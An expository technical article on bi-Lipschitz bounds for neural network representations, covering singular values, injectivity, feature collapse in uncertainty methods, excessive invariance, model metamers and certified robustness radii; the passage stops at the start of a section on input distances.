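# Bi-Lipschitz conditions on neural representations

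## The two-sided bound and what its constants mean

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The hidden representation of an input is the list produced by one of the last layers, before the network computes its answer, and the entries of this list are the features. A bi-Lipschitz condition requires the distance between the features of two inputs to stay between two positive constant multiples of the distance between the inputs.

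Take two inputs of two numbers each, x = (0, 0) and x' = (3, 4). The straight-line distance between them is 5. Suppose the network gives the first input the features (1, 1) and the second the features (1, 3), which lie 2 apart. For this pair the ratio of feature distance to input distance is 2/5, or 0.4. For another pair it might be 0.05, or 7. The bi-Lipschitz condition sets a floor and a ceiling for the ratio, and the same floor and ceiling have to hold for every pair:

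L1 · d(x, x') ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ L2 · d(x, x')

The feature map h is the part of the network that turns an input x into its features h(x). The term in double bars is the distance between two feature vectors. L1 and L2 are fixed positive numbers, with L1 no larger than L2. The term d(x, x') is the distance between the inputs, which we have to choose how to measure. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, want a distance that reflects meaningful differences. For two sentences, it would depend on their meaning rather than the number of edits between them. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, use straight-line distance for both inputs and features, which makes the constants easiest to interpret.

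If the inequality holds for some L1 and L2, it also holds for any smaller L1 and any larger L2. The constants of a network are therefore the largest L1 and the smallest L2 for which it holds. This smallest L2 is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) call the property given by the lower bound "sensitivity" and the one given by the upper bound "smoothness". Sensitivity means that the features change when the input changes, which rules out feature collapse, where inputs that are far apart receive nearly the same features. Smoothness means that a small change in the input changes the features only a little. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi use "minimal sensitivity" and "maximal sensitivity" for the two sides, but reserving "sensitivity" for the lower bound causes less confusion.

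The condition comes from metric geometry, the study of spaces through the distances in them. Lower bounds for network layers date back to at least 2013, when *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* derived them for max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) proved upper and lower bounds for residual blocks, layers that add a learned function to their own input, as part of a design for networks that can also run backwards. In 2020, researchers applied the condition to uncertainty estimation in two methods that use a single network's features to recognise unfamiliar inputs, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) and SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). Liu and colleagues, who developed SNGP, consider the geometric results well established and only the application to uncertainty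 apparently new.

### Linear maps, singular values and the Jacobian

Let h send (x1, x2) to (3x1, 0.5x2). Two inputs that differ by 1 in only the first coordinate have features 3 apart, and two that differ by 1 in only the second have features 0.5 apart. Two that differ by 1 in both coordinates are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart and have features √9.25 ≈ 3.04 apart, so the ratio of feature distance to input distance is 2.15. No pair has a ratio above 3 or below 0.5, so L2 = 3 and L1 = 0.5. The map turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 0.5.

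Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it stretches or shrinks, each by its own factor. These directions stay perpendicular afterwards, except any that the matrix maps to zero. The factors are the singular values of the matrix, and the largest is its spectral norm. Freeman and Haider (2025) recall in *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* that, for a linear map that sends no nonzero input to zero, the best lower and upper constants are the smallest and largest singular values.

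Multiplying all features by 10 changes the constants from 0.5 and 3 to 5 and 30, but their ratio L2/L1 is still 6. This ratio, called the distortion, measures how unevenly the map stretches the distances between different pairs of inputs. L1 on its own carries little information, because the next layer can undo the change of scale by dividing by 10. With an L1 of 0.5, a map hardly deforms anything if L2 is 0.6, but it stretches some differences a thousand times as much as others if L2 is 500.

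Some papers use one constant for both bounds. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a map κ-bi-Lipschitz if the ratio of output distance to input distance stays between 1/κ and κ. This definition is compact, but it depends on scale. A map that multiplies every distance by 10 has distortion 1, meaning no deformation, yet it requires κ = 10.

A neural network is not linear, and its stretching differs from place to place. Close to a single input, though, it is nearly linear. For a small step v,

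h(x + v) ≈ h(x) + J(x)v

where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i changes with the jth number of the input. The singular values of J(x) thus give the local stretching at x, direction by direction.

### Layers in sequence

Suppose one layer multiplies any distance by at least a1 and at most a2, and the next by at least b1 and at most b2. Together they multiply any distance by at least a1·b1 and at most a2·b2. With more layers, the lower bound is the product of all the lower constants, and the upper bound is the product of all the upper ones.

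The product of the layers' lower constants may be smaller than the network's L1, and the product of their upper constants may be larger than its L2, because the pair of points that one layer stretches most or least need not be the pair that the next layer does. For example, if the map above, with factors 3 and 0.5 along the two axes, is followed by a map with factors 0.5 and 3, together they multiply every distance by 1.5, so L1 = L2 = 1.5 and the distortion is 1. The products are 0.25 and 9, which would allow a distortion of 36.

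Kinoshita and Toyoizumi measured the slack in a very simple case. They trained networks to fit the line y = 50x, using spectral normalization to limit the upper constant to a chosen value L. This method rescales each layer's weight matrix to cap its spectral norm. A tight method would fit the line as soon as L reached 50, but these networks fitted it only from about L = 100. We can't infer much about deep image models from a factor of two on a straight line, but the gap can be much wider. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) describes the product estimate as potentially far from tight.

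The product of the layers' lower constants can be 0 even when the layers together have a positive lower constant. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, a ReLU layer that never gives two inputs the same output is followed by a second ReLU. The second ReLU alone has a lower constant of 0, since it sends both −1 and −2 to 0. But the first layer never outputs a negative number, so the second ReLU changes nothing, and the pair keeps the first layer's positive lower constant.

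### Why the Jacobian settles L2 but not L1

If the domain is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, L2 equals the supremum of the Jacobian's largest singular value over the domain. Each small step along the segment from x to x' moves the features by at most this supremum times the length of the step. The features therefore trace a path no longer than the supremum times the length of the segment, and the straight-line distance between the path's end points cannot exceed its length. Pairs that lie very close together in the direction of greatest stretching come arbitrarily close to this bound, so no smaller constant works. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol et al., 2020) takes this identity from Federer (1969).

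The same argument proves much less about L1. If the smallest singular value is at least 1 everywhere, the path of the features is at least as long as the segment, but it can bend round and end close to where it began. L1 can never exceed the smallest singular value found anywhere, but local stretching gives no positive lower bound on it.

The inverse map gives another explanation of the asymmetry. A map with a positive L1 has an inverse on the set of its features, and L1 is 1 divided by the Lipschitz constant of that inverse. The argument for L2 would apply to the inverse if the set of features were convex, but it usually is not, because most points on the segment between h(x) and h(x') are not the features of any input. If a smooth invertible network maps all of space onto all of space, the set of features is convex, and the smallest singular value does give L1.

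The lower constant L1 can be smaller than a map's local stretching at any point, even when the input is a single number. Two ReLU units with weights 1 and −1 map x to the pair (max(x, 0), max(−x, 0)). Positive numbers land on the horizontal axis and negative ones on the vertical axis, so the map folds the number line into a right angle at 0. Its local stretching is exactly 1 everywhere except at the fold, where it is not differentiable. For a positive number a and a negative number −b, the feature distance is √(a² + b²) and the input distance is a + b. The ratio of feature distance to input distance is smallest when a = b, where it is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. For example, 1 and −1 are 2 apart, but their features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart. Two numbers of the same sign have a ratio of 1, which is the largest possible, so L1 = 1/√2 and L2 = 1.

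The true L1 of a ReLU layer can be smaller than the local figure, although researchers once conjectured that the two were equal. Puthawala and colleagues found a counterexample and called the smallest-singular-value estimate too optimistic. Freeman and Haider extended the counterexample to every dimension. If a ReLU layer's weight vectors are those of an injective linear map together with their negatives, its L1 is exactly 1/√2 times the local figure.

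They also proved that if a ReLU layer never gives two inputs the same output, its L1 is at least half the local figure, which limits the damage in one layer. The proof uses the midpoint between two inputs. Any unit that is active at the midpoint (not set to zero by the ReLU) is active at one or both of the inputs. If it is active at both, it passes on the full difference between them in its own direction, and if it is active at only one, it passes on at least half. The earlier guarantee by Puthawala and colleagues had a factor of 1/√(2m) instead of one half, where m is the number of units. For a layer of 1,000 units, that is about 0.02. The best possible factor is still unknown, but it lies between 1/2 and 1/√2. With a factor of one half per layer, the guarantee still becomes about a thousand times weaker over ten layers.

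No such limit exists for maps in general. The map from t to (cos t, sin t) winds the number line around a circle of radius 1. The point moves at speed 1, so the only singular value is 1 at every t, and no test of the Jacobian could detect a problem. On a range of three quarters of a turn, the two ends are 3π/2 ≈ 4.71 apart as inputs and √2 ≈ 1.41 apart as features, and the ratio of these distances gives L1 ≈ 0.30. On a range longer than one turn, t and t + 2π have identical features, so L1 is 0. *Regularized Autoencoders via Relaxed Injective Probability Flow* (2020) notes that the same can happen in models that generate images, where the surface of generated images can intersect itself even if all singular values are positive.

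Zhan and colleagues prove that a diffeomorphism on a connected domain is κ-bi-Lipschitz exactly when all its singular values lie between 1/κ and κ, provided distances are measured along the curved sets of inputs and features. This is consistent with the examples above because a diffeomorphism cannot map distant points to the same feature, and the theorem does not use straight-line distances. On three quarters of a turn, the distance along the circle equals the distance in t, so κ = 1, but the straight-line L1 is still 0.30. The 0.30 applies to methods that compare features by straight-line distance, such as SNGP.

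### Injectivity and a positive L1

A map is injective if it never gives different inputs the same features. A positive L1 implies injectivity, but an injective map can have L1 = 0. For example, the map that sends x to x³ is injective, because no two real numbers have the same cube. But it takes 0.1 and −0.1, which are 0.2 apart, to values 0.002 apart, a ratio of 0.01. For 0.01 and −0.01 the ratio is 0.0001, and it approaches 0 as the inputs get closer to 0. The derivative is zero at that one point, which is enough to rule out a positive L1 for the whole map.

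The lower bound can also fail because the map brings distant points close together. For example, the map that sends each t in [0, 2π) to the point at angle t on the unit circle is one-to-one, but it sends values just above 0 and just below 2π to points that are arbitrarily close together.

This second kind of failure cannot happen on a compact domain, which for ordinary sets of numbers or vectors means a bounded set that includes its boundary. Zhan and colleagues prove that a continuous map on a compact domain is injective exactly when it separates distant inputs, meaning that for every distance δ there is some positive ε such that all pairs at least δ apart have a ratio above ε. For x³ on the range from −1 to 1, any positive ε below δ²/4 works. Feature collapse concerns inputs that are far apart, so this weaker guarantee may be all a user needs. However, the theorem gives no value for ε,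 which could be as small as one millionth.

Injectivity alone is easy to obtain. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) points out that replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, is enough. A leaky ReLU layer is injective whenever its weight matrix is, so the quantity worth studying for these layers is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. For example, a layer with one unit, a weight of 1 and a slope of 0.01 has a lower constant L1 of 0.01, so its inverse has a Lipschitz constant of 100.

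That constant matters in practice because computers round numbers. Running the network backwards can magnify a small rounding error in the features by a factor of up to 1/L1. Behrmann and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network whose blocks each multiply one of two coordinates by 0.1 and add a constant to it. Each block is invertible in exact arithmetic, but ten in a row reduce L1 to about 10⁻¹⁰, so a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ in the features can become an error of 100 in the recovered input.

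### Bounds everywhere, near one input and on the data

The constants also depend on which pairs of inputs are included. Removing pairs never lowers L1 or raises L2. For the circle map, L1 was 0.30 on three quarters of a turn and 0 on two turns. A claim that a network is bi-Lipschitz is therefore incomplete without a specified set of inputs.

A global bound covers every pair in the input space. Some maps have no global constants. For example, x² gets steeper without limit, although its L2 is finite on any bounded range. A local bound covers the pairs in a small neighbourhood of one input, where the singular values of the Jacobian are a reliable guide. Training penalties on the Jacobian act at this level. In their paper on invertible residual networks, Behrmann and colleagues reject such a penalty for their purpose because it reduces the spectral norm only locally and guarantees nothing elsewhere.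 Puthawala and colleagues say that a smallest singular value away from zero at the training examples is necessary but not sufficient for injectivity. This is right for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. For smooth maps, the condition is necessary for a positive L1 but not for injectivity, since x³ is injective even though its derivative is zero at x = 0.

A bound on the data covers only pairs from a given sample, and it is the easiest to satisfy. A finite sample has finitely many ratios, so the smallest is positive unless two inputs receive exactly the same features. Such a bound can mean little, as Zhan and colleagues illustrate with 20 points on a V-shaped curve, which an autoencoder compresses to one number per point and then reconstructs. Ordinary autoencoders with hidden layers of 2, 16 and 256 units all sent stretches from the two arms of the V to overlapping codes. More capacity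 did not fix this in their small example, but a penalty on distant pairs with close codes, combined with bi-Lipschitz regularization, kept the arms apart at both widths shown, 16 and 256.

For real images, a bound on the data can differ drastically from a bound everywhere. Behrmann, Vicol and their co-authors tested a version of Glow, an image model that is invertible by construction, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They ran images forwards through the model and then backwards, and compared the result with the original. On CIFAR-10 the mean error was 0.00006. On three kinds of random noise, the reconstruction was infinite for all 10,000 images of each kind. It was also infinite for 37% of a set of texture images and 25% of a set of photographs of places. A Residual Flow, a model built from blocks with global bounds in both directions, reconstructed CIFAR-10 less exactly, with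 a mean error of 0.03, but never produced an infinite value on any of the sets. Images unlike the training data did not always break Glow. Its error on photographs of house numbers, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, was as small as on CIFAR-10.

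## What the lower and the upper bound each guard against

Someone who studies a network through its features sees distances between features and wants to know something about the inputs. The lower bound makes this step possible. If the features of x and x' lie within ε of each other, then L1 · d(x, x') ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ ε, and dividing by L1 gives

d(x, x') ≤ ε/L1

With L1 = 0.5, two inputs whose features are 0.1 apart are at most 0.2 apart. With L1 = 0.001, they can be up to 100 apart, and with L1 = 0, there is no limit.

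A common way to inspect a network is to take a new input and look up the training example with the nearest features. If that example lies within ε of the input in feature space, the lower bound L1 guarantees that the two are within ε/L1 in input space, so the input is familiar. If an input is at least D away from every training example, its features are at least L1·D away from those of every training example, and a detector that thresholds feature distance below L1·D will flag it.

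People also use the nearest example as an explanation ("the network treats this image like that one"), which requires the upper bound as well. Let a be the training example with the nearest features and b the example that is truly nearest to x. Then

L1 · d(x, a) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(a)‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(b)‖ ≤ L2 · d(x, b)

so a is at most L2/L1 times as far from x as b is. With a distortion of 6 and a true nearest neighbour at distance 1, the example found through the features lies within 6. With a distortion of 1,000, it could be almost anything in the training set.

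Another way to inspect features is to reconstruct an input from them. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) describes this method, feature inversion, as a search for the input x0 that minimizes ‖h(x) − h(x0)‖. If the search stops at a feature distance of ε, the reconstruction is within ε/L1 of x. Without a positive L1, the search can find an input that looks nothing like x but has exactly the same features. A single good reconstruction doesn't prove that L1 is large, because a search from a different starting point might find a different match.

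### Feature collapse and how training can cause it

Feature collapse is easiest to see in two dimensions. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two round clouds of points. They then passed a grid of unrelated points through it, marking one point far from the clouds with a star. The network mapped the plane onto a single line, and the star landed on top of one of the classes. Any method that uses feature distance to detect unfamiliar inputs would treat the star as an ordinary member of that class. A second network, with residual connections and spectral normalization, preserved the relative distances between the points.

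A classifier can flatten the perpendicular direction without raising its training error, because only the direction from one cloud to the other matters for telling the classes apart. Liu and colleagues saw the same collapse on two interlocking half-moons. Replacing the last layer with one that responds to feature distance did not fix this, since the model stayed confident near unfamiliar points whose features had already merged with those of the training data.

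The method that van Amersfoort and colleagues propose, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), passes the features to a Gaussian process. This is a model that predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples and becomes less certain as the similarity falls. A function called the kernel computes the similarity from the feature distance. In the usual choice it is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Deep kernel learning trains the network and the Gaussian process together by maximizing the probability of the training labels. For regression, the logarithm of this probability is, up to a constant,

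−½ log|A| − ½ yᵀA⁻¹y

where y is the list of training labels. The matrix A holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples, multiplied by a learned scale, with a learned amount of noise added on the diagonal. The second term measures how well the model fits the labels. The first is a complexity penalty, which costs less when the determinant |A| is small.

The determinant shrinks as examples become more alike. For two examples with similarity k and no noise or scaling, it is 1 − k², which is 0.75 at k = 0.5, about 0.02 at k = 0.99, and 0 when the features coincide. Here, unlike in an ordinary Gaussian process, the network can move the examples. Van Amersfoort and colleagues rely on an earlier result that, at the best value of the scale, the fit term equals −N/2 for N examples, regardless of the features. They conclude that training can raise the objective without limit by pushing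 examples together, provided the learned noise also goes to zero.

They describe this as features becoming collinear. But with the usual kernel, two rows of the similarity matrix have to become proportional, which happens when two examples receive the same features. Three examples with distinct features along a straight line still give a positive determinant.

Through the learned scale, the training objective rewards merging examples with the same label and penalizes merging examples with opposite labels. A calculation with two examples and no noise shows this. If both labels are 1, the objective at the best scale rises from −1 at similarity 0 to about 1.65 at similarity 0.99, and it grows without limit as the features converge. If the labels are 1 and −1, it falls from −1 to about −3.65 over the same range.

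The proof covers only training examples, so it doesn't show that the star must land on top of a cloud. Unfamiliar inputs did land there in the two-cloud experiment, which is a plausible side effect because a network that flattens a direction for its training examples will often flatten it for other inputs too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also note that a real network's limited capacity keeps the objective from going to infinity.

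Removing the incentive requires a limit on the distortion L2/L1, not just a lower bound on L1, because DUE's kernel divides feature distances by a length scale that is also adjusted in training. A network could keep L1 at 1, stretch the direction between the classes by a factor of 1,000 and increase the length scale to match. Examples of the same class would then again be nearly identical under the kernel.

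Ordinary classifiers show a related contraction called neural collapse. Late in training, when the training error has stopped falling but the loss still decreases, the features of each class contract towards their class average. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish this from feature collapse, which concerns any distinct inputs, but use it as a warning sign. At each layer they divide the within-class variance by the total variance, and they treat a ratio below 0.2 as collapse. The ratio falls towards the end of the network, so they attach their uncertainty model to an earlier layer and leave the network unchanged. Like the distortion, this ratio does not change when all features shrink by the same factor. But it averages over training examples, so a high value does not guarantee a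 positive L1 and is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

Accuracy does not reveal problems in how a network arranges its features, because two networks with equal accuracy can arrange them very differently. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks on the half-moons dataset, each with two hidden layers of 17 units, and both reached about 99% accuracy. In a two-dimensional projection, the features of the two classes overlapped for one network and were separate for the other. The overlap must partly be an effect of the projection, since a network with 99% accuracy still separates the classes somewhere in its features.

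### Excessive invariance

Networks trained on photographs also give very different inputs the same outputs. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two ways to fool a classifier. An attacker can alter an input to change the prediction without changing the true class, or to change the true class without changing the prediction. They call the second kind of altered input an invariance-based adversarial example.

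They built an image classifier to find such examples directly. It can also be run backwards, and it has as many outputs as the image has numbers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it used 1,000 of the outputs as class scores (logits) and ignored the rest. Its error was 29.5%, against 30.4% for the widely used ResNet-18, so the results aren't due to an unusually bad classifier.

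Jacobsen and colleagues combined the 1,000 class scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. Almost any content could go with any set of scores. They then found the same failure in ResNet-152, which cannot be run backwards, by adjusting an image step by step until its scores approximately matched those of another.

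Jacobsen and colleagues checked the failure on a synthetic task with a known rule. Points lay on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and the classifier had to identify the sphere. It reached 100% accuracy, but they could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one did not use, did not have this weakness on the same points.

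The network is invertible, so its full output preserves all the information in an image. But the classifier uses only 1,000 of the output numbers, so images that differ only in the others get the same class scores. A lower bound therefore protects only the layer for which it holds, so an L1 measured on the full output doesn't guarantee that a smaller set of numbers computed from it will also keep different images apart.

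Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. This loss measures how well the class scores predict the label, so once a few features suffice for that, using the others doesn't reduce it further. On handwritten digits, a second classifier trained on the ignored numbers did even better than the original. To remedy this, they train the network against such a second classifier, so that the ignored numbers stop carrying information about the class.

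To test the remedy, they added a shortcut to images of digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel identified the digit during training, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each digit had its own background texture during training, and the test images had random textures.

| Network and loss | Test error without the pixel | Test error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
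| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three networks made almost no errors on the training data. Jacobsen and colleagues highlight gains of almost 38 and around 28 percentage points, but these come from comparing the last row with the ResNet, so they are partly due to the change of architecture. Within the invertible network, the new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. This supports their account of the cause, though an error of 35% on handwritten digits is still very high.

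### Model metamers

In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. Similarly, a model metamer is an input that differs from a reference input but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network. The search for model metamers is the same as feature inversion, except that researchers hope to learn from the cases where it fails to recover the reference input.

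In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from white noise and changed it by gradient descent until its activations at one stage of a network matched those of a natural image or sound. They accepted a result only if the two sets of activations matched far better than those of random pairs of training examples on three separate measures, and only if the network assigned both inputs to the same class. People then tried to recognize the generated images and sounds.

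Participants sorted metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They did well on metamers from early stages but fell to near chance, about 6%, on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks classified these metamers as accurately as the originals. The pattern was the same for two speech recognition networks, where participants picked a spoken word out of 793. Networks trained without labels also showed this mismatch with human recognition, so labels and their associated loss cannot be the only cause.

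The decline with depth occurs because each stage of a feedforward network computes its output from the previous stage alone. If two inputs have identical activations at one stage, they also have identical activations at every later stage, so the set of merged inputs can grow with depth but cannot shrink.

A metamer at input distance D and feature distance ε from its original shows that L1 is at most ε/D. However, the distance d in the bi-Lipschitz condition doesn't measure human recognition. An image can become unrecognizable through changes that are small in straight-line distance, and a recognizable image can be far from its original. The metamers of Feather and colleagues also mainly show that noise can share features with photographs. This is a problem for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which could fail to flag noise that has the features of a dog. If the inputs are always photographs,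 two ordinary photographs with the same features would be worse.

To classify images, a network has to ignore some differences, such as an object's position. Feather and colleagues therefore tested whether other networks recognized a network's metamers, and found that the other networks' recognition was a good predictor of how well people recognized them. Much of what a network ignores is thus specific to that network and not required by its task.

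According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), training on deliberately perturbed images helped most among the methods that Feather and colleagues tried, but no method closed the gap between the models and human perception.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks remain unrecognizable. But when the search matched several networks by switching between them every few steps, it could produce natural-looking, recognizable images even for late layers. The lower bound helps to explain this. If we concatenate the features of two networks, the distance between two inputs is at least as large in the joint features as in either network alone. The L1 of the joint features is therefore at least the larger of the two networks' L1 values, and two inputs can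 have nearly the same joint features only if both networks give them nearly the same features.

### The radius within which a readout cannot change

The upper bound guards against small input changes overturning a decision made from the features h(x). Many networks end in a linear readout, which gives class i the score w_i · h(x) + b_i, where w_i is a weight vector and b_i is a constant. Researchers also train such readouts, called linear probes, on the hidden features of a trained network to test whether those features contain particular information.

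Suppose class i leads class j by a gap m, and we change the input by δ. The constants cancel, so the gap changes by (w_i − w_j) · (h(x + δ) − h(x)). The size of this product is at most the product of the two lengths, and the upper bound limits the second length to L2·‖δ‖. The gap therefore shrinks by at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ · L2 · ‖δ‖, and class i stays ahead as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (L2 · ‖w_i − w_j‖)

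With a gap of 2, a weight distance of 1 and L2 = 4, the radius is 0.5, so no change shorter than 0.5 can put j ahead of i. With more than two classes, we compute the radius for each rival class and take the smallest. For a probe with weights w that outputs "yes" when its score is above a threshold, the radius is the distance between the score and the threshold, divided by L2·‖w‖.

Rescaling the features doesn't affect this guarantee, because a readout with weights a tenth of the size makes up for features ten times as large. The guarantee therefore depends on how far the features can move relative to the distance they would have to move to change the decision, not on a small L2 alone.

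Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors*, prove a version of the guarantee that uses one number for the whole readout. Their radius is the gap to the closest rival divided by 2·‖A‖·L, where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm of the full weight matrix and L bounds how fast the features change near x. The distance between two rows of a matrix is at most √2 times its spectral norm, so for the same L the pairwise formula gives a radius at least √2 times as large. In the example, if the two weight vectors are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), the single-number version gives a radius of only about 0.35.

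A Lipschitz bound that only has to hold near one input can be tighter than a global one. A ReLU unit far below its threshold stays at zero under any small change to the input, so its weights don't affect the output. Muthukumar and Sulam leave out such units and multiply the spectral norms of the smaller matrices that remain. In typical settings, this gave a constant two to three times smaller than the global one. The smaller constant is valid only while those units stay at zero, so the guaranteed radius cannot extend beyond the region where they do.

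The guarantee excludes adversarial examples, usually defined as inputs that the network assigns to another class after a change too small for a person to notice. The formula also gives the smallest L2 consistent with a successful attack. If the gap is 2, the weight distance is 1, and a change of length 0.01 overturns the decision, L2 must be at least 200. But a network with an L2 of 200 may have no adversarial example near x, because the steepest stretching may occur elsewhere or in a direction that the readout ignores.

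### Why each bound needs the other

Suppose we require only that L2 be at most 4. A map that sends every input to (0, 0) meets this requirement, since its L2 is 0. A classifier built on these features has no adversarial examples because it gives the same answer for every input, but the features are worthless for the same reason.

Suppose we require only that L1 be at least 0.5. The map that sends (x1, x2) to (1,000,000·x1, 1,000·x2) has L1 = 1,000, so it meets this requirement. But a change of 0.001 in x1 moves the features by 1,000, as far as a change of 1 in x2 does. With a gap of 2 and a weight distance of 1, the guaranteed radius is two millionths. The map's distortion is 1,000, and rescaling the features would not reduce it.

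We can bring any finite L2 below any positive upper bound by scaling the features down enough, and any positive L1 above any lower bound by scaling them up enough. Imposing both bounds at once limits the distortion.

Experiments show that protecting a classifier against small disturbances does not necessarily protect it against excessive invariance. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. Such training teaches the classifier to give the same answer throughout a ball around each example, which is wrong for any images of another class inside the ball. Feather and colleagues also found that some changes to a network made its metamers more recognizable without making it more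 robust.

According to Liu and colleagues, the upper bound keeps the features from reacting to meaningless disturbances, such as pixel noise, and the lower bound keeps them from ignoring meaningful differences. But the inequality measures differences between inputs only by the distance d. If a little noise and a change of one digit into another have the same length under d, the same bounds apply to both, and a map with low distortion must change the features by similar amounts in each case.

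### Whether a small Lipschitz constant causes collapse

Franchi and colleagues argue that the usual aim of a small Lipschitz constant encourages the collapse that the lower bound is meant to prevent. Their method, LDU (latent discriminant deterministic uncertainty), therefore puts no Lipschitz constraints on the network. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, give the same argument for a similar method, DDAR.

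Both rely on a theorem about concentration, the tendency of a function of many random numbers to stay close to its average. Let X be a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let f turn such a list into a single number with Lipschitz constant K. Then, for every t > 0,

P(|f(X) − average of f| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−t² / (2K²σ²))

A smaller K makes the right-hand side smaller, so the values of f cluster more closely around their average. Franchi et al. and Zhang et al. infer from this that a smaller K increases feature collapse.

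The theorem is correct, but the inference fails if we can rescale the features. With K = 1 and σ = 1, the probability of a deviation above 3 is at most 0.022. Dividing f by 10 gives K = 0.1, and the probability of a deviation above 0.3 is again at most 0.022. Every deviation shrinks by a factor of ten, but so do the distances between inputs that we want to tell apart, so their relative positions don't change.

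The identity map, which returns its input unchanged, shows the same thing without any rescaling. Each feature is a single number with K = 1, so the theorem applies to it, yet the map preserves every distance exactly. Each feature can concentrate around its average without the representation collapsing, because many small differences in separate features add up to a large distance.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect a larger constant K to help, because increasing K only loosens the upper limit on the spread. A function can have a very large K because it is steep in one tiny region, even if it is flat everywhere else.

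One part of the argument survives rescaling, and it concerns the number of features. Integrating the inequality over all t shows that the variance of a single feature is at most 4·L2²·σ², since no feature changes faster than the whole list. For two independent random inputs, the mean squared distance between their k features is twice the sum of the variances, so at most 8k·L2²·σ². Between the inputs themselves it is 2d·σ². Dividing one by the other and taking the square root gives

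typical stretching ≤ 2·√(k/d)·L2

where "typical" refers to root-mean-square distances. With 3,072 input numbers, as in a small CIFAR-10 photograph, and the 640 features of DUE's network, the limit is 0.91·L2, which is hardly a restriction. With 10 features it is 0.11·L2, so most pairs must stretch far less than the pair that stretches most. A sharper standard result, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, removes the factor 2. The map that keeps k of the d coordinates and drops the others then meets the limit exactly.

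This remaining effect depends on typical stretching relative to maximal stretching, and scaling up the features increases both by the same factor. Raising L2 therefore does not reduce it, but using more features does. The calculation also assumes that inputs vary independently in all d directions. Neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values, so the calculation's figures for images are only illustrative.

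Franchi and colleagues did not consistently find the predicted harm. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without a Lipschitz constraint and used its confidence to pick out photographs of house numbers. The AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, was 0.84 with the constraint and 0.80 without. On synthetic street scenes, where the network had to label every pixel, the constraint lowered the AUROC for unfamiliar objects from 0.86 to 0.84. It also reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions from 69% to 54%. Such a large drop suggests that the constraint was too tight for the network to fit the data well, which is a different problem from concentration.

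The absolute size of the features does matter when the next step has a fixed scale. In the kernel that Liu and colleagues use for SNGP, the similarity of two inputs is exp(−‖h(x) − h(x')‖²/2), with no adjustable length scale. Two inputs whose features are 2 apart have a similarity of 0.14, but shrinking all features by a factor of 10 raises it to 0.98. A small L2 can then hide differences that remain in the features. DUE avoids this by learning the length scale, starting from the average distance between the features of training examples.

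LDU and DDAR also avoid this problem because they compare an input's features with a set of learned reference vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Shrinking all features by the same factor lowers the Lipschitz constant but leaves every angle unchanged, so the comparison stays the same.

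## Which input distance the bound refers to

Since the bi-Lipschitz inequality measures input changes only by the distance d, it can protect meaningful changes only through their size under d.

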